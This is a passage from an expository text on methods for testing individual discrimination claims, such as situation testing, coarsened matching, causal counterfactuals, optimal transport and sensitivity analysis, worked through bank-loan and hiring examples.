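Matching on another attribute can make the comparison worse if that attribute is a product of discrimination. Benson, Li and Shue (2021), in *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, studied 30,000 management-track employees of a large retail chain. Women were rated higher than men for performance but lower for "potential". In a summary for MIT's business school, Somers reports that women's potential ratings were 8.3% lower than men's and that women were 14% less likely to be promoted. The potential ratings accounted for 30–50% of the promotion gap. They also seem to have been too low for women, who went on to outperform men with the same rating.

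Suppose a company promotes everyone whose ratings for performance and potential add up to at least 8. A woman has a 5 for performance and a 2 for potential, but an unbiased manager would have given her a 3 for potential. If an auditor matches on both ratings, her peers are men with a 5 and a 2, whom the company also passed over. The auditor finds no discrimination because the men were matched to her on the biased rating.

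Jung and colleagues describe the same problem in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (US Supreme Court, 1971). The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which ruled out most of its Black employees, and the Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. An auditor who compared only people with the same education would have hidden the disparity at issue. Criminal records can have a similar effect. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) point out in *Systemic Discrimination* that discrimination by the police can lead to unequal results for equally qualified job applicants, even when the employer's rule ignores race.

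One remedy is to leave the tainted attribute out. Matching the woman on performance alone would bring in men with a 5 and a 3, whom the company promoted. But if the potential rating also contains some real information, leaving it out brings back the problem of missing facts, because some of the promoted men may have had more potential than she did.

Jung and colleagues propose a way to count an attribute, such as a diploma, only to the extent that it predicts the outcome the decision-maker legitimately cares about. The auditor uses all the available information to estimate the probability of that outcome, for example that an applicant will repay a loan, and then compares people with the same estimated probability. The researchers tried this on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than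 white people who were equally likely to be carrying one. The gap was substantially larger than the one found by the usual method, which controls for every recorded attribute.

This approach requires a clear goal and a fair measure of success. The police either find a weapon or they don't, but a university would struggle to agree on how to measure a good professor. If a company measured success by its managers' ratings, any bias in those ratings would carry over into the test. The two people in a matched pair may also look quite different on paper, which makes the comparison less persuasive to a judge.

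The auditor could instead correct the woman's potential rating to a 3 and look for men who match the corrected record. That would be an adjusted comparison, and the auditor would have to defend the size of the correction.

### No comparable person in the dataset

A search for the nearest neighbours always produces somebody, however far away. Suppose every man in the bank's files earns at least 100,000 and has at least 30,000 in his account. The closest possible man is then at a Gower's distance of

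½ × (20,000/100,000 + 6,000/40,000) = ½ × (0.2 + 0.15) = 0.175

from the complainant. He scores 250,000 points, and every other man scores at least as much, so the bank approved them all. If it refused the women near her, situation testing reports the largest possible difference of 1. Trying other values of *k* would not expose the problem, since all the men have the same result.

A maximum distance prevents this error, but it leaves the complainant without a result. In *Discrimination in machine learning algorithms*, Pappadà and Pauli adapt a technique called coarsened exact matching, which sorts numerical attributes into bands and matches people who fall into the same bands. Their score for a complainant is

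D = y − ȳ,

where *y* is 1 if she was successful and 0 if not, and *ȳ* is the success rate among her matches from the other group. A negative score suggests discrimination. If she has no match on all the attributes, the method falls back on a match that uses fewer of them.

Suppose the complainant at the bank is in a salary band from 80,000 to just under 90,000 and a balance band from 20,000 to just under 25,000. Everyone in both bands has fewer than 215,000 points, so the bank refused them all. If any of them are men, her score is 0 − 0 = 0. If none are, the auditor might match on salary alone. If the bank approved 40% of the men in her salary band, her score becomes 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, entirely because some of those men had larger balances. With no attributes left to match on, the auditor would compare her with all the men. The bank approved about 61% of them in the simulation, so her score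 would be −0.61.

The result depends on which attributes the auditor adds first, so Pappadà and Pauli average it over many random orders. Everyone gets a score, but the average can mix close comparisons with very crude ones. Bands also create arbitrary boundaries. The man with 84,000 and 25,200 is close to the complainant but falls into the next balance band, so he does not count as her match. In tests on census and parole records, the method was more sensitive than a search for the 32 nearest neighbours. Pappadà and Pauli suggest this may be partly because some of its matched groups are very small, and small groups also make a rate less reliable.

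### People who never reached the decision

A dataset of final decisions contains only the people who reached the final stage. If there was discrimination at an earlier stage, the remaining people from the two groups may not be comparable, even when their records look the same.

Suppose a recruiter gives job applicants a score from 1 to 10. He shortlists men who score at least 5 but only women who score at least 7. A panel then hires men with at least 7 and women with at least 8. The dataset omits the scores, and everyone on the shortlist looks alike in all other respects. With one man and one woman at each score, the figures are as follows.

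| | Scores on the shortlist | Hired | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 3 of 4 | 0.25 |
| **Men** | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 4 of 6 | 0.33 |

The panel holds women to a higher standard, but it appears to favour them slightly because the recruiter's bias had already removed the weaker women. If the dataset included the scores, an auditor could compare the woman and the man who each scored 7 and see that the panel hired only him. That comparison would still not help the women who scored 5 or 6, because they never reached the panel and have no row in its dataset.

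The remedy is to obtain records from the earlier stage, if anyone kept them. Bhutta and colleagues asked whether mortgage lenders discouraged minority borrowers from applying. A credit check is recorded even if the borrower never applies, so the researchers compared the number of checks with the number of applications for each group at similar credit scores. They found no consistent sign that lenders discouraged minority borrowers more. Relative to the number of checks, Black borrowers applied somewhat more often than white borrowers, and Hispanic borrowers somewhat less often. This test was less precise, because the data on credit checks covered people who already had a mortgage. The researchers also could compare only totals, since they did not link each check to an application.

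Earlier bias can also affect the final decision through the records of people who passed the earlier stages. In a field experiment reported in the 2025 version of their paper, Bohren and colleagues found that racial discrimination builds up over several rounds of hiring. Employers discriminated more against inexperienced workers, which made it harder for them to gain the experience that later employers rewarded. An auditor who matches applicants for a senior job on experience would treat the result of that earlier discrimination as a legitimate difference. Experiments like this can trace the process from one round to the next, but because they use new applications, they cannot reconstruct what happened to a particular complainant years ago.

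### Small errors and changing neighbours

Even with the right attributes and plenty of comparable people, small errors in the records can change who counts as a neighbour. A balance depends on the day the bank reads it, and an applicant may round their salary. Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, works out how large these errors can be before the set of neighbours changes.

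The key quantity is the separation margin, the gap between the farthest person included among the *k* neighbours and the nearest person left out:

γ = r_min − r_max,

where *r_max* is the distance to the farthest neighbour and *r_min* is the distance to the nearest non-neighbour. Suppose that errors move each record by a distance of at most ε. The distance between two people can then change by at most 2ε, because both of their records can move. In the worst case the farthest neighbour moves 2ε farther away and the nearest non-neighbour comes 2ε closer, which reduces the margin by 4ε. Maity's theorem follows:

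if γ > 4ε, the *k* nearest neighbours stay the same.

The man nearest to the bank's complainant is at a distance of 0.035, and the next nearest is at 0.0875. With *k* = 1, the margin is 0.0525, so the nearer man is certain to remain her peer as long as ε is below about 0.0131. That allows an error of up to about 2,600 in each person's salary or about 1,050 in each person's balance, but not both. Account balances can easily vary by more than 1,050 within a month. A larger error might not change her peer, but the theorem would no longer guarantee that he stays the same. If two people are tied for the last place among the neighbours, the margin is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

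A change of neighbours matters only if it changes the result. Maity considers audits that give each neighbour a score and take the average. If no single score is larger than *M* in absolute value, the average *A* can move by at most

|A − A′| ≤ (M/k) × |R|,

where *R* is the set of people who are neighbours either before or after the errors, but not both. Replacing one person adds two people to *R*, the one who leaves and the one who arrives. With ten neighbours and *M* = 1, one replacement therefore gives a limit of 0.2. For a refusal rate this is twice as cautious as necessary, since replacing one of ten people can change the rate by at most 0.1.

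Situation testing compares two such rates, and both can change. If the bank refused eight of the ten nearest women and five of the ten nearest men, replacing one person in each group could cut the difference from 0.3 to 0.1.

Maity tested the theory on three standard datasets: Adult Income, Bank Marketing and COMPAS, which concerns criminal defendants. The audit measured how closely a model's prediction for each person agreed with its predictions for their ten nearest neighbours. Maity then added random errors to the records 30 times while keeping the predictions fixed. With errors of up to 0.05, no distance changed by more than 0.066 (the theoretical limit was 0.1) and no margin shrank by more than 0.047 (the limit was 0.2). The results for errors of up to 0.20 (a fifth of a standard deviation if the whole error fell on one attribute) were as follows.

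| Dataset | Neighbourhoods unchanged | Average size of R | Average movement in the score | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 76.5% | 0.520 | 0.0024 | 0.052 |
| Bank Marketing | 70.5% | 0.634 | 0.0015 | 0.063 |
| COMPAS | 51.5% | 2.196 | 0.0043 | 0.220 |

Almost half of the neighbourhoods in COMPAS changed, but the scores barely moved, probably because most of the new neighbours had the same prediction as the people they replaced. A change of neighbours can matter more for someone close to a cut-off, where one neighbour may have been approved and the next refused. The women whom situation testing flagged in the bank simulation were in this position, so an average over a whole dataset is a poor guide to their cases.

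The experiments also drew each person's neighbours from the whole dataset, without separating women from men. Maity's framework covers neighbour audits in general, including comparisons across groups. The theorem applies to each group's neighbours separately, but the percentages in the table may not carry over, because searching within one group leaves fewer candidates and the margins may differ.

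### What an auditor should report

Many of these problems don't show up in the difference in refusal rates alone. The auditor should therefore report how far the complainant is from each neighbour in both groups, in money or years as well as on the scaled distance. In the example where every man earned at least 100,000, readers would then see that the nearest man had 20,000 more in salary and 6,000 more in the bank than the complainant. The auditor should also report the separation margin and an estimate of how accurate the records are.

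The auditor should also compare the two sets of neighbours with each other and judge any gap by how much it affects the decision. Among the cases that Alvarez and Ruggieri flagged in their simulation, the men's average salary was only 2% higher than the women's and their average balance only 1% higher. Under the bank's formula, those gaps add up to about 3,080 points, while the women were on average only 163 points short of the threshold.

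Finally, the auditor should report results for several values of *k*. In the simulation, the number of women flagged by situation testing rose almost fourfold as *k* went from 15 to 250. If *k* is large enough to include everyone, the difference in refusal rates becomes the raw gap between the groups, which is just over 20 percentage points here. A difference that appears only at large values of *k* may therefore reflect the general gap between women and men rather than how the bank treated people like the complainant.

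## Counterfactual representatives: working out the complainant's other record

The bank's formula refuses every man with the complainant's salary and balance, so her claim depends on her counterfactual representative, the record she would have had as a man. That record should change everything her sex affected and nothing else. To work out those changes, the auditor needs a theory of how sex influences salary and savings.

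### Writing the theory as equations

A structural causal model expresses such a theory as a list of equations, one for each attribute. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, took the idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and applied it to automated decisions. Each equation has the form

Vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, Uᵢ).

Here *Vᵢ* is a recorded attribute, such as salary, and its "parents" *paᵢ* are the recorded attributes that directly cause it. *Uᵢ* covers every other influence on the attribute and is not in the dataset.

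For the bank's applicants, suppose that

salary = U₁ − 15,000 × A

and

balance = 0.3 × salary − 1,200 × A + U₂,

where *A* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The salary remainder, *U₁*, might reflect education and experience, and the balance remainder, *U₂*, might reflect thrift or a gift from a relative. Being a woman lowers the balance by 1,200 directly and by another 4,500 because she is saving out of a smaller salary.

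The equations work in one direction only. A pay rise of 10,000 adds 3,000 to the balance, but a gift of 3,000 paid into the account does not change the salary.

These equations simplify Alvarez and Ruggieri's simulation, in which the losses vary from woman to woman and average 15,000 and 1,200. Alvarez and Ruggieri regard such a model as a view of the problem that experts and other interested parties have agreed on, which may not be the only or the correct one.

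### The three steps

The auditor starts with *abduction*, which means inferring the complainant's remainders from her record. Her salary is 80,000 and her balance is 24,000, so

U₁ = 80,000 + 15,000 = 95,000

and

U₂ = 24,000 − 0.3 × 80,000 + 1,200 = 1,200.

Next comes the *action*. The auditor changes *A* from 1 to 0 and leaves the two remainders alone.

The last step is *prediction*, in which the auditor recomputes whatever depends on sex, working out causes before their effects. The salary becomes 95,000. The balance becomes 0.3 × 95,000 + 1,200 = 29,700, because a higher salary would have allowed her to save more. The bank's formula then gives 95,000 + 5 × 29,700 = 243,500 points, above the threshold of 225,000.

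| | Salary remainder | Balance remainder | Salary | Balance | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complainant | 95,000 | 1,200 | 80,000 | 24,000 | 200,000 | refused |
| Her counterfactual representative | 95,000 | 1,200 | 95,000 | 29,700 | 243,500 | approved |
| A man with her actual record | 80,000 | 0 | 80,000 | 24,000 | 200,000 | refused |

The man in the last row has the same record as the complainant, but his remainders are smaller. He earns 80,000 without having lost anything because of his sex. If he had been a woman, his salary would have been 65,000 and his balance 18,300. Comparing Clara with Mike raised the same objection, that he may have written his 12 papers under easier conditions, and the equations quantify it.

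An adjustment does not always help the complainant. Alvarez and Ruggieri describe a woman with a salary of 35,000, whose male representative has a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. He would score only 120,056 points, so the bank would refuse him too.

Abduction required only subtraction here because each equation adds a single remainder. In other models, the unobserved quantities are less certain. Kusner and colleagues used data on 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, and assumed that an unobserved quantity, "knowledge", affects a student's earlier grades, admission test score and first-year law school grades. Chance also affects all three, so a student's record is compatible with a range of values for knowledge, and the student has many possible representatives, some more likely than others.

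### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues use these representatives to define a standard for decision rules. A rule is counterfactually fair if, for every record *x*, every group *a*, every possible decision *y* and every other group *a′*,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) is the decision a person would receive if the auditor set their protected attribute to *a′* and kept their remainders. Both sides of the equation condition on the person's actual record and group, which are the evidence about the remainders. The bank's rule fails the test because the complainant's probability of refusal is 1 as a woman and 0 as a man, and a rule that fails for one person fails the test.

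The definition compares a person with herself, not with a man who has the same record, and the two comparisons can lead to opposite verdicts on the same rule. Suppose the bank instead scored all applicants on the salary and balance they would have had as men. It would approve the complainant, with 243,500 points, and refuse the man with the same record, who would still have 200,000. This new rule is counterfactually fair, but an auditor who compared exact matches would conclude that the bank discriminates against men. The bank's existing rule passes the exact-match test but is counterfactually unfair.

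The new rule also needs each applicant's sex as an input to calculate how much to add. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone will overcharge that group. If it considers both colour and race, it can estimate how much of a customer's preference for red is related to aggressive driving. In a linear model, the resulting prices are counterfactually fair. Using sex or race in this way conflicts with Žliobaitė's advice that a model should not use the protected attribute when making decisions.

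Meeting the standard can also make predictions less accurate. In the law school data, the typical error (root-mean-square error) in predicting first-year grades was 0.873 for a model that used everything, including race and sex, and 0.894 for one that left those two out. It rose to 0.929 for a model that used only the inferred knowledge, and to 0.918 for one that used the remainders of the earlier grades and test scores. The loss is modest, and predicting first-year grades accurately may not be the right goal, because those grades may reflect discrimination.

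### Does luck belong to the person?

In the three steps above, the complainant keeps her whole remainder, including any part due to luck. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) instead infer a student's underlying ability and draw the rest of her record afresh from what students of that ability in the other group achieve. For example, if a noisy neighbour disrupted her homework, the effect of that disruption does not carry over to her counterfactual record.

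An auditor at the bank might treat the salary remainder as the complainant's own and the balance remainder as luck. In Alvarez and Ruggieri's simulation, the balance remainder is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2,500. A man earning 95,000 would then have 28,500 in his account on average and need more than 26,000 for the loan, so his chance of approval is about 84%. If the complainant's balance remainder were drawn again, with her still a woman earning 80,000, she would have 22,800 on average and need more than 29,000, so her chance would be under 1%.

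Her claim still looks strong, but it has become less personal. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that, under their approach, a rule is counterfactually fair exactly when women and men of the same ability face the same distribution of outcomes. This compares groups, though narrow ones. The complainant could object that her balance was higher than expected because she is careful with money, and that the auditor is wrong to treat this as chance.

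### Adjusting only for unfair effects

Counterfactual fairness corrects for every effect of sex, but some effects may be acceptable. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, do not consider the admissions gap at Berkeley unfair, because it arose from women's choice of departments. They call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person's sex been different only along the unfair causal paths.

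At the bank, sex lowers the complainant's score along three paths:

| Path | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Lower salary, which the bank counts directly | 15,000 |
| Lower salary, which reduces what she can save | 5 × 0.3 × 15,000 = 22,500 |
| Lower balance for other reasons | 5 × 1,200 = 6,000 |

The total is 43,500 points, and she needs more than 25,000 of them back to be approved. If the whole effect on her salary is unfair but the remaining effect on her balance is fair, the auditor restores 37,500 points and the bank would approve her. If only the remaining effect on her balance is unfair, the auditor restores 6,000 points, which brings her to 206,000, and the bank would refuse her.

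No single path is enough for her to succeed, and even the first and third together restore only 21,000 points. Her claim therefore depends on counting the money she would have saved from a higher salary and at least one of the other effects.

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes the general procedure. The auditor works through the attributes in causal order, passing on the changed value along the chosen paths and the actual value along all the others. To restore only the savings, for example, the auditor would compute the balance from a salary of 95,000 but enter the complainant's actual salary of 80,000 in the bank's formula. The balance is then 28,500, and the record scores 222,500. This record is harder to interpret than an ordinary representative, because it combines her actual salary with savings from a salary she never had. If the auditor chooses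 every path, the procedure gives the ordinary representative.

Chiappa and Gillam designed a method for making fair predictions that infers the remainders, removes the unfair effects and recomputes the attributes that depend on them. They contrast it with an earlier method that averages over the affected attributes. At the bank, averaging would ignore what this woman actually earned and saved. Their correction keeps that information and adds back only what she unfairly lost.

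The hard part is deciding which paths are unfair. Kusner and colleagues would accept the Berkeley gap if applicants controlled their choice of course. The bank could similarly argue that women earn less because they choose lower-paid careers. But Alvarez and Ruggieri suggest that the lower salaries in their simulation could represent women who were discouraged from entering well-paid, male-dominated jobs. The equation subtracts 15,000 from every woman's salary in either case, so the parties have to decide by other means whether the path is unfair.

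Clara's case involves the same choice between the effect of motherhood alone (one path) and the whole difference between the sexes (all paths). *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that a causal framework helps because it makes explicit the assumptions behind intuitive ideas of fairness. With such a framework, Clara and the university could at least see which arrow they disagree about.

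### Matching ranks

Auditors seldom have equations they can defend, so researchers have looked for ways to construct a representative from the decision dataset itself. With a single attribute, the auditor can find the complainant's rank among women and give her representative the same rank among men. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2025), in *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals*, use height as an example. The counterpart of a woman of 5'4" is not a man of 5'4", who would be short for a man, but one of perhaps 5'10". In symbols,

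x′ = F_m⁻¹(F_w(x)),

where *F_w(x)* is the share of women at or below *x*, and *F_m⁻¹* finds the value with the same share of men at or below it.

This gives the causal answer under two conditions. The attribute must rise with the remainder in both groups, so that ranking people by salary also ranks them by remainder. The remainders must also have the same distribution among women and men. A woman at the 40th percentile for salary then has a remainder at the 40th percentile, and with that remainder she would also have been at the 40th percentile for salary among men.

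The bank's salary equation meets the first condition. If the second also holds, women's salaries are 15,000 below men's at every rank, and matching ranks gives the complainant a salary of 95,000, as the equations did.

But suppose women apply for loans only when they are doing rather well, so that every female applicant's remainder is 5,000 higher. The gap in the dataset is then only 10,000 at every rank, and her representative earns 90,000. The auditor underestimates her loss because the women in the files are not typical.

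Ranks don't work for attributes with no natural order, such as occupation or neighbourhood. Fernandes Machado and colleagues ask, for example, what job the male counterpart of a female nurse would have. Their method replaces each category with a set of probabilities predicted from the rest of the person's record. It then adjusts those probabilities to fit the other group, and the auditor can convert them back to a single category by picking the most likely one.

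That conversion can itself introduce errors. In a German credit dataset, one applicant was borrowing for a car, but one of their models gave that purpose a probability of 40.9% and gave equipment 42.4%. Picking the more likely category would change the loan's purpose to equipment even if the auditor had changed nothing else.

### Moving one group onto the other

Records usually have several attributes, and people can rank high on one and low on another. *Optimal transport* deals with all of them at once. It pairs the members of one group with members of the other so that the average cost of the differences is as small as possible:

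minimise (1/n) Σᵢ c(xᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

where *f(xᵢ)* is the man paired with woman *i*, and *c* is the cost of the difference between their records. With equal numbers of women and men, each man can be used only once. This is why a woman's counterpart need not be the man most like her, as in situation testing. If the men as a group earn more, the counterparts as a group must earn more too.

Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, turned this idea into a test for discrimination. They look for people for whom the model's decision would change if it received their counterpart's record instead of their own. In one experiment, they used data from a Chicago police list of people at risk of involvement in violence to build a deliberately biased model that relied on age and drug arrests. The model marked 3,683 Black people as high risk, and 1,290 of them had white counterparts whom it marked as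 low risk. Of the 37,877 Black people it marked as low risk, only four had counterparts whom it marked as high risk.

When Black and colleagues kept one person fixed and redrew the rest of the sample, the exact pairing gave that person a drastically different counterpart. This is a serious weakness in an individual complaint, because the complainant's comparator would depend on who else applied. To address the instability, the researchers trained a neural network to approximate the pairing, which gave steadier results. The network generates a new record instead of picking a real person as the exact method does.

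They also compared their transport method with the causal model of Kusner and colleagues on the law school data. The task was to predict whether a student would finish the first year in the top half of the class. Changing race from Black to white moved 811 students from the bottom half to the top under the causal model and 835 under transport, and no student moved down under either method.

These totals are very close, but they support an individual complaint less than they seem to. The students whom transport moved up tended to have higher grades and test scores, so the two methods picked out somewhat different students. The model also used race as an input, and changing that input would have raised some predictions regardless of the grades and scores the two methods constructed.

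Transport adds back every difference between the groups, whatever its cause. When Black and colleagues matched only people whom the original police scores put at high risk, some older Black people received younger white counterparts because the white people in that category were all quite young. This is not evidence that race had changed anyone's age. Black and colleagues therefore present their results as a starting point for investigation, not as proof that group membership caused a decision.

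### Following the causal order

Pairing whole records can also scramble the relations between attributes. Take an invented dataset with two women and two men:

| | Salary | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| First woman | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Second woman | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| First man | 70,000 | 40,000 |
| Second man | 90,000 | 10,000 |

The men earn 10,000 more at each rank. But the pairing that minimizes the square of the total difference matches people by balance. This makes the first man the second woman's counterpart, so she would supposedly have earned 10,000 less as a man.

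*Sequential transport* avoids this by changing one attribute at a time, causes before effects. *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Fernandes Machado, Voitsitska and colleagues, 2026) uses a causal graph to set the order but does not need the equations. The second woman has the higher of the two women's salaries, so her representative gets the higher of the men's, 90,000. The auditor then looks at the balances of men with that salary and sets the representative's balance at 10,000.

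At the bank, the auditor would match the complainant's salary by rank and get 95,000. If the balance remainders are spread as in the simulation, she has a higher balance than about 68% of the other women earning 80,000. The man at the same rank among men earning 95,000 has a balance of 29,700. The resulting record is the same as the one from the three steps, but the auditor would not need to know that people save 0.3 of their salary or that women lose a further 1,200.

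The auditor still needs to know that salary affects balance, not the reverse, and needs enough men earning about 95,000 to estimate the ranks. To interpret the result causally, the auditor must also assume, among other things, that no unrecorded factor influences both group membership and the other attributes. Without such assumptions, Fernandes Machado and colleagues treat the result as a description of how the groups differ, as they do with their own analysis of race in COMPAS.

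### When the shortcuts give the causal answer

In the simplified bank case, all of these methods agree. If the remainders have the same distribution in both groups, the men's records are the women's records with 15,000 added to every salary and 5,700 to every balance. Those are the average differences under any pairing the auditor chooses. Squaring the distances gives large differences extra weight, so the total squared distance is smallest when every woman's record moves by exactly the average. The complainant's counterfactual record again has a salary of 95,000 and a balance of 29,700.

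In *Fairness Through Matching*, Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that optimal transport gives the same record as the causal model if the equations are linear, the attributes affect one another in the same way in both groups, and the remainders are independent and normally distributed. The remainders may be more spread out in one group, as long as the factor is the same for every attribute. If the men's remainders are 1.2 times as spread out as the women's, a woman who earns 5,000 more than the average woman becomes a man who earns 6,000 more than the average man.

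Outside such cases, there is no general reason to expect agreement. Many pairings turn the women's records into the men's. One gives the best-paid woman the salary of the worst-paid man, the second-best-paid woman the salary of the second-worst-paid man, and so on. Optimal transport picks the pairing with the smallest differences, which is a sensible default, but discrimination may not have worked in a way that keeps those differences small. An auditor who uses the method to avoid assumptions about causes still has to make some before treating the result as what would have happened to the complainant.

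### One person under one model

Unlike an average man, a counterfactual representative differs from woman to woman, because it keeps each woman's remainders. For a woman with a salary of 40,000 and a balance of 12,000, the equations give a man with 55,000 and 17,700. He would score 143,500 and the bank would refuse him too, so her claim fails. The average man in the simulation has a salary of 100,000 and a balance of 30,000, which the bank would approve. If he were the comparator, every woman the bank refused would appear to have a case.

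The auditor worked out the representative's record from the equations and the decision on his application from the bank's formula, rather than observing either. The bank's files may contain no man with exactly 95,000 and 29,700, and no loan officer ever considered the representative's application.

If these equations are right, the comparison supports the claim that the bank would have lent to this woman had she been a man. Errors in the equations would carry over into that claim. With rank matching or transport alone, the auditor can say only that the bank lends to men whose position among men matches hers among women.

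If a judge rejects the equations, the representative is much weaker evidence than a matched peer. It then shows only that the bank's formula approves people with a salary of 95,000 and a balance of 29,700, which the bank would readily admit.

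## How far a constructed record can be trusted

The bank's obvious defence is to dispute the equations. Its files show what each person earns, but not what the same person would earn if they were of the other sex. Different equations can therefore fit the files equally well and still give the same woman different representatives.

### Two models that fit the same salaries

Suppose that women's salaries average 80,000 and men's 95,000, and that both vary symmetrically around the average with a standard deviation of 10,000. One model is

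salary = 95,000 − 15,000 × A + U,

where *A* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and the remainder *U* varies symmetrically around zero. Another is

salary = 95,000 − 15,000 × A + (1 − 2A) × U.

The two equations are identical for men, but for women the second subtracts *U* where the first adds it. Because *U* is symmetric, both give the same distribution of salaries, so no amount of salary data can distinguish the models. The average loss is also 15,000 in both models.

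The two models give different results for individuals. A woman who earns 90,000 earns 10,000 more than the average woman. Under the first model her remainder is 10,000, and she would earn 105,000 as a man. Under the second her remainder is −10,000, and she would earn 85,000 as a man. The first model preserves everyone's rank, while the second reverses it, so the best-paid women would have been the worst-paid men.

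The choice of model can decide a case. If she has 26,000 in her account, she scores 220,000 points and the bank refuses her. Her balance remainder is 200 under the balance equation used for the bank's other applicants. The rank-preserving model then gives a man with a salary of 105,000 and a balance of 31,700, who scores 263,500 and gets the loan. The rank-reversing model gives a man with a salary of 85,000 and a balance of 25,700, who scores 213,500 and is refused. The data also fit a third model, in which a person's pay as a woman is unrelated to their pay as a man. Under that model, if salaries are normally distributed, her chance of approval as a man is about 71%.

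To get a single answer, the auditor has to assume that salary rises with the remainder in both groups, which preserves rank. Even an experiment could not test this. If researchers could assign sex at conception by coin toss and follow thousands of people into adulthood, they would get a trustworthy estimate of the average loss, because the women and men would start with the same mix of remainders. But each participant would live as only one sex, and all three models predict the same two sets of salaries. Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, call assumptions that link a person's outcomes in two such worlds "cross-world" assumptions, and describe them as partly untestable.

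Other knowledge can still make a complete reversal hard to believe. Suppose that education accounts for 6,000 of this woman's 10,000 lead over the average woman, and would add as much to a man's earnings. The models then differ only on the other 4,000. Her representative earns 105,000 if that part of the lead carries over to him and 97,000 if it reverses, and the bank would approve him either way.

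Alvarez and Ruggieri argue for preserving rank on the grounds that, if women have to work harder than men for the same salary, a woman who has done well among women should have done well among men. This is persuasive when the obstacles are similar for all women. But suppose two women each earn 80,000, and one lost 5,000 because of her sex while the other lost 25,000. As men, they would have earned 85,000 and 105,000, but matching ranks would give both the same counterfactual salary.

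### How large the salary loss has to be

The original complainant, with 80,000 and 24,000, earns exactly the average for women in this example. Preserving or reversing salary ranks therefore gives her the same 95,000, and her case depends more on the size of the loss. Call the assumed salary penalty *p* and leave the other assumptions unchanged. Her representative earns 80,000 + p and has 25,200 + 0.3p in his account, so his score is

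80,000 + p + 5 × (25,200 + 0.3p) = 206,000 + 2.5p.

The bank approves him only if *p* exceeds 7,600. At 7,000 he scores 223,500 and the bank refuses him. At 15,000, the figure in the original equations, he scores 243,500.

The average gap in pay is 15,000, but an auditor might choose a lower figure for the salary penalty. If the men who apply for loans are older than the women, and pay rises with age, some of the gap is due to age. Factors such as age could explain as much as 7,300 of the gap, nearly half, without changing the verdict. If the bank also disputes the 1,200 that the equations subtract directly from women's balances, they could explain less than 5,000, because without that loss the salary penalty would have to exceed 10,000.

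Even a correct average leaves some doubt about how much salary this woman lost. In Alvarez and Ruggieri's simulation, about 7% of women lose 7,500 or less. However, a judge only has to decide whether she probably lost more than 7,600, not exactly how much she lost, and evidence about her career might be a better guide to that than a national average.

### Hidden common causes

Salary and balance may share a cause that the files omit. Wealthy parents, for example, can pay for a good education and also put money into their child's account. The equations rule this out by treating the two remainders as independent. Alvarez and Ruggieri call the assumption that there are no hidden common causes "particularly deceitful", because it is hard to test and hard to do without. They expect the dataset to contain everything relevant that the decision-maker used. The bank's files meet this expectation,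 since its formula uses only salary and balance, but they still omit parental wealth, which affects both.

Suppose people save only 0.1 of any extra salary, but parental wealth makes it look like 0.3. If women and men have equally wealthy parents, the complainant's full representative stays the same. Women's balances are still 5,700 lower on average, so the representative still has a salary of 95,000 and a balance of 29,700. The explanation for the 5,700 changes, with lower pay now accounting for 1,500 and other effects of sex for 4,200.

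The new split matters if a court considers only the lower salary and the resulting loss of savings unfair. Under the original equations, the auditor would restore 37,500 points and the bank would approve the loan. With the corrected savings rate, the auditor restores 15,000 + 5 × 1,500 = 22,500 points. The score is then 222,500, and the bank refuses the loan. In nonlinear models, a hidden common cause can also distort the full representative.

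Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, developed a way to measure how unmeasured confounding affects counterfactual fairness. They adapted sensitivity analysis, a technique that goes back to research on smoking and lung cancer. They first fitted a causal model with independent remainders and trained a predictor that was counterfactually fair under it. They then fitted a model whose remainders could be correlated up to a chosen limit, and used it to generate a counterfactual record for each person. They measured unfairness as the average squared difference between the predictions for the actual and counterfactual records.

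Kilbertus and colleagues tried this on the law school data that Kusner and colleagues used, again predicting first-year grades with race as the protected attribute. Unfairness rose noticeably at small correlations, changed only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. They suspect that a slight flaw in the model caused the first rise and numerical instability caused the second. Negative correlations raised unfairness less than positive ones. A second test, which used the 2014 staff survey of Britain's National Health Service to predict employees' health from their satisfaction with their job, their manager and the organisation, showed a similar pattern. In both tests, unfairness stayed below that of ordinary predictors, whether or not those predictors used race.

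That last comparison is weaker than it looks. For the ordinary predictors, the researchers measured how far the predictions were from the fair predictor's, not how much they changed when race changed. The results are also averages, so a few people could have fared much worse. The hidden causes in these tests linked the recorded attributes to one another but not to race, so the tests do not cover a case in which the male applicants are older than the female ones.

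For a more practical use of the method, Kilbertus and colleagues suggest finding the smallest correlation that could produce an unacceptable level of unfairness, so that experts can judge whether it is plausible. In a dispute at the bank, the auditor would look for the smallest correlation that changes the loan decision.

### Several rival models

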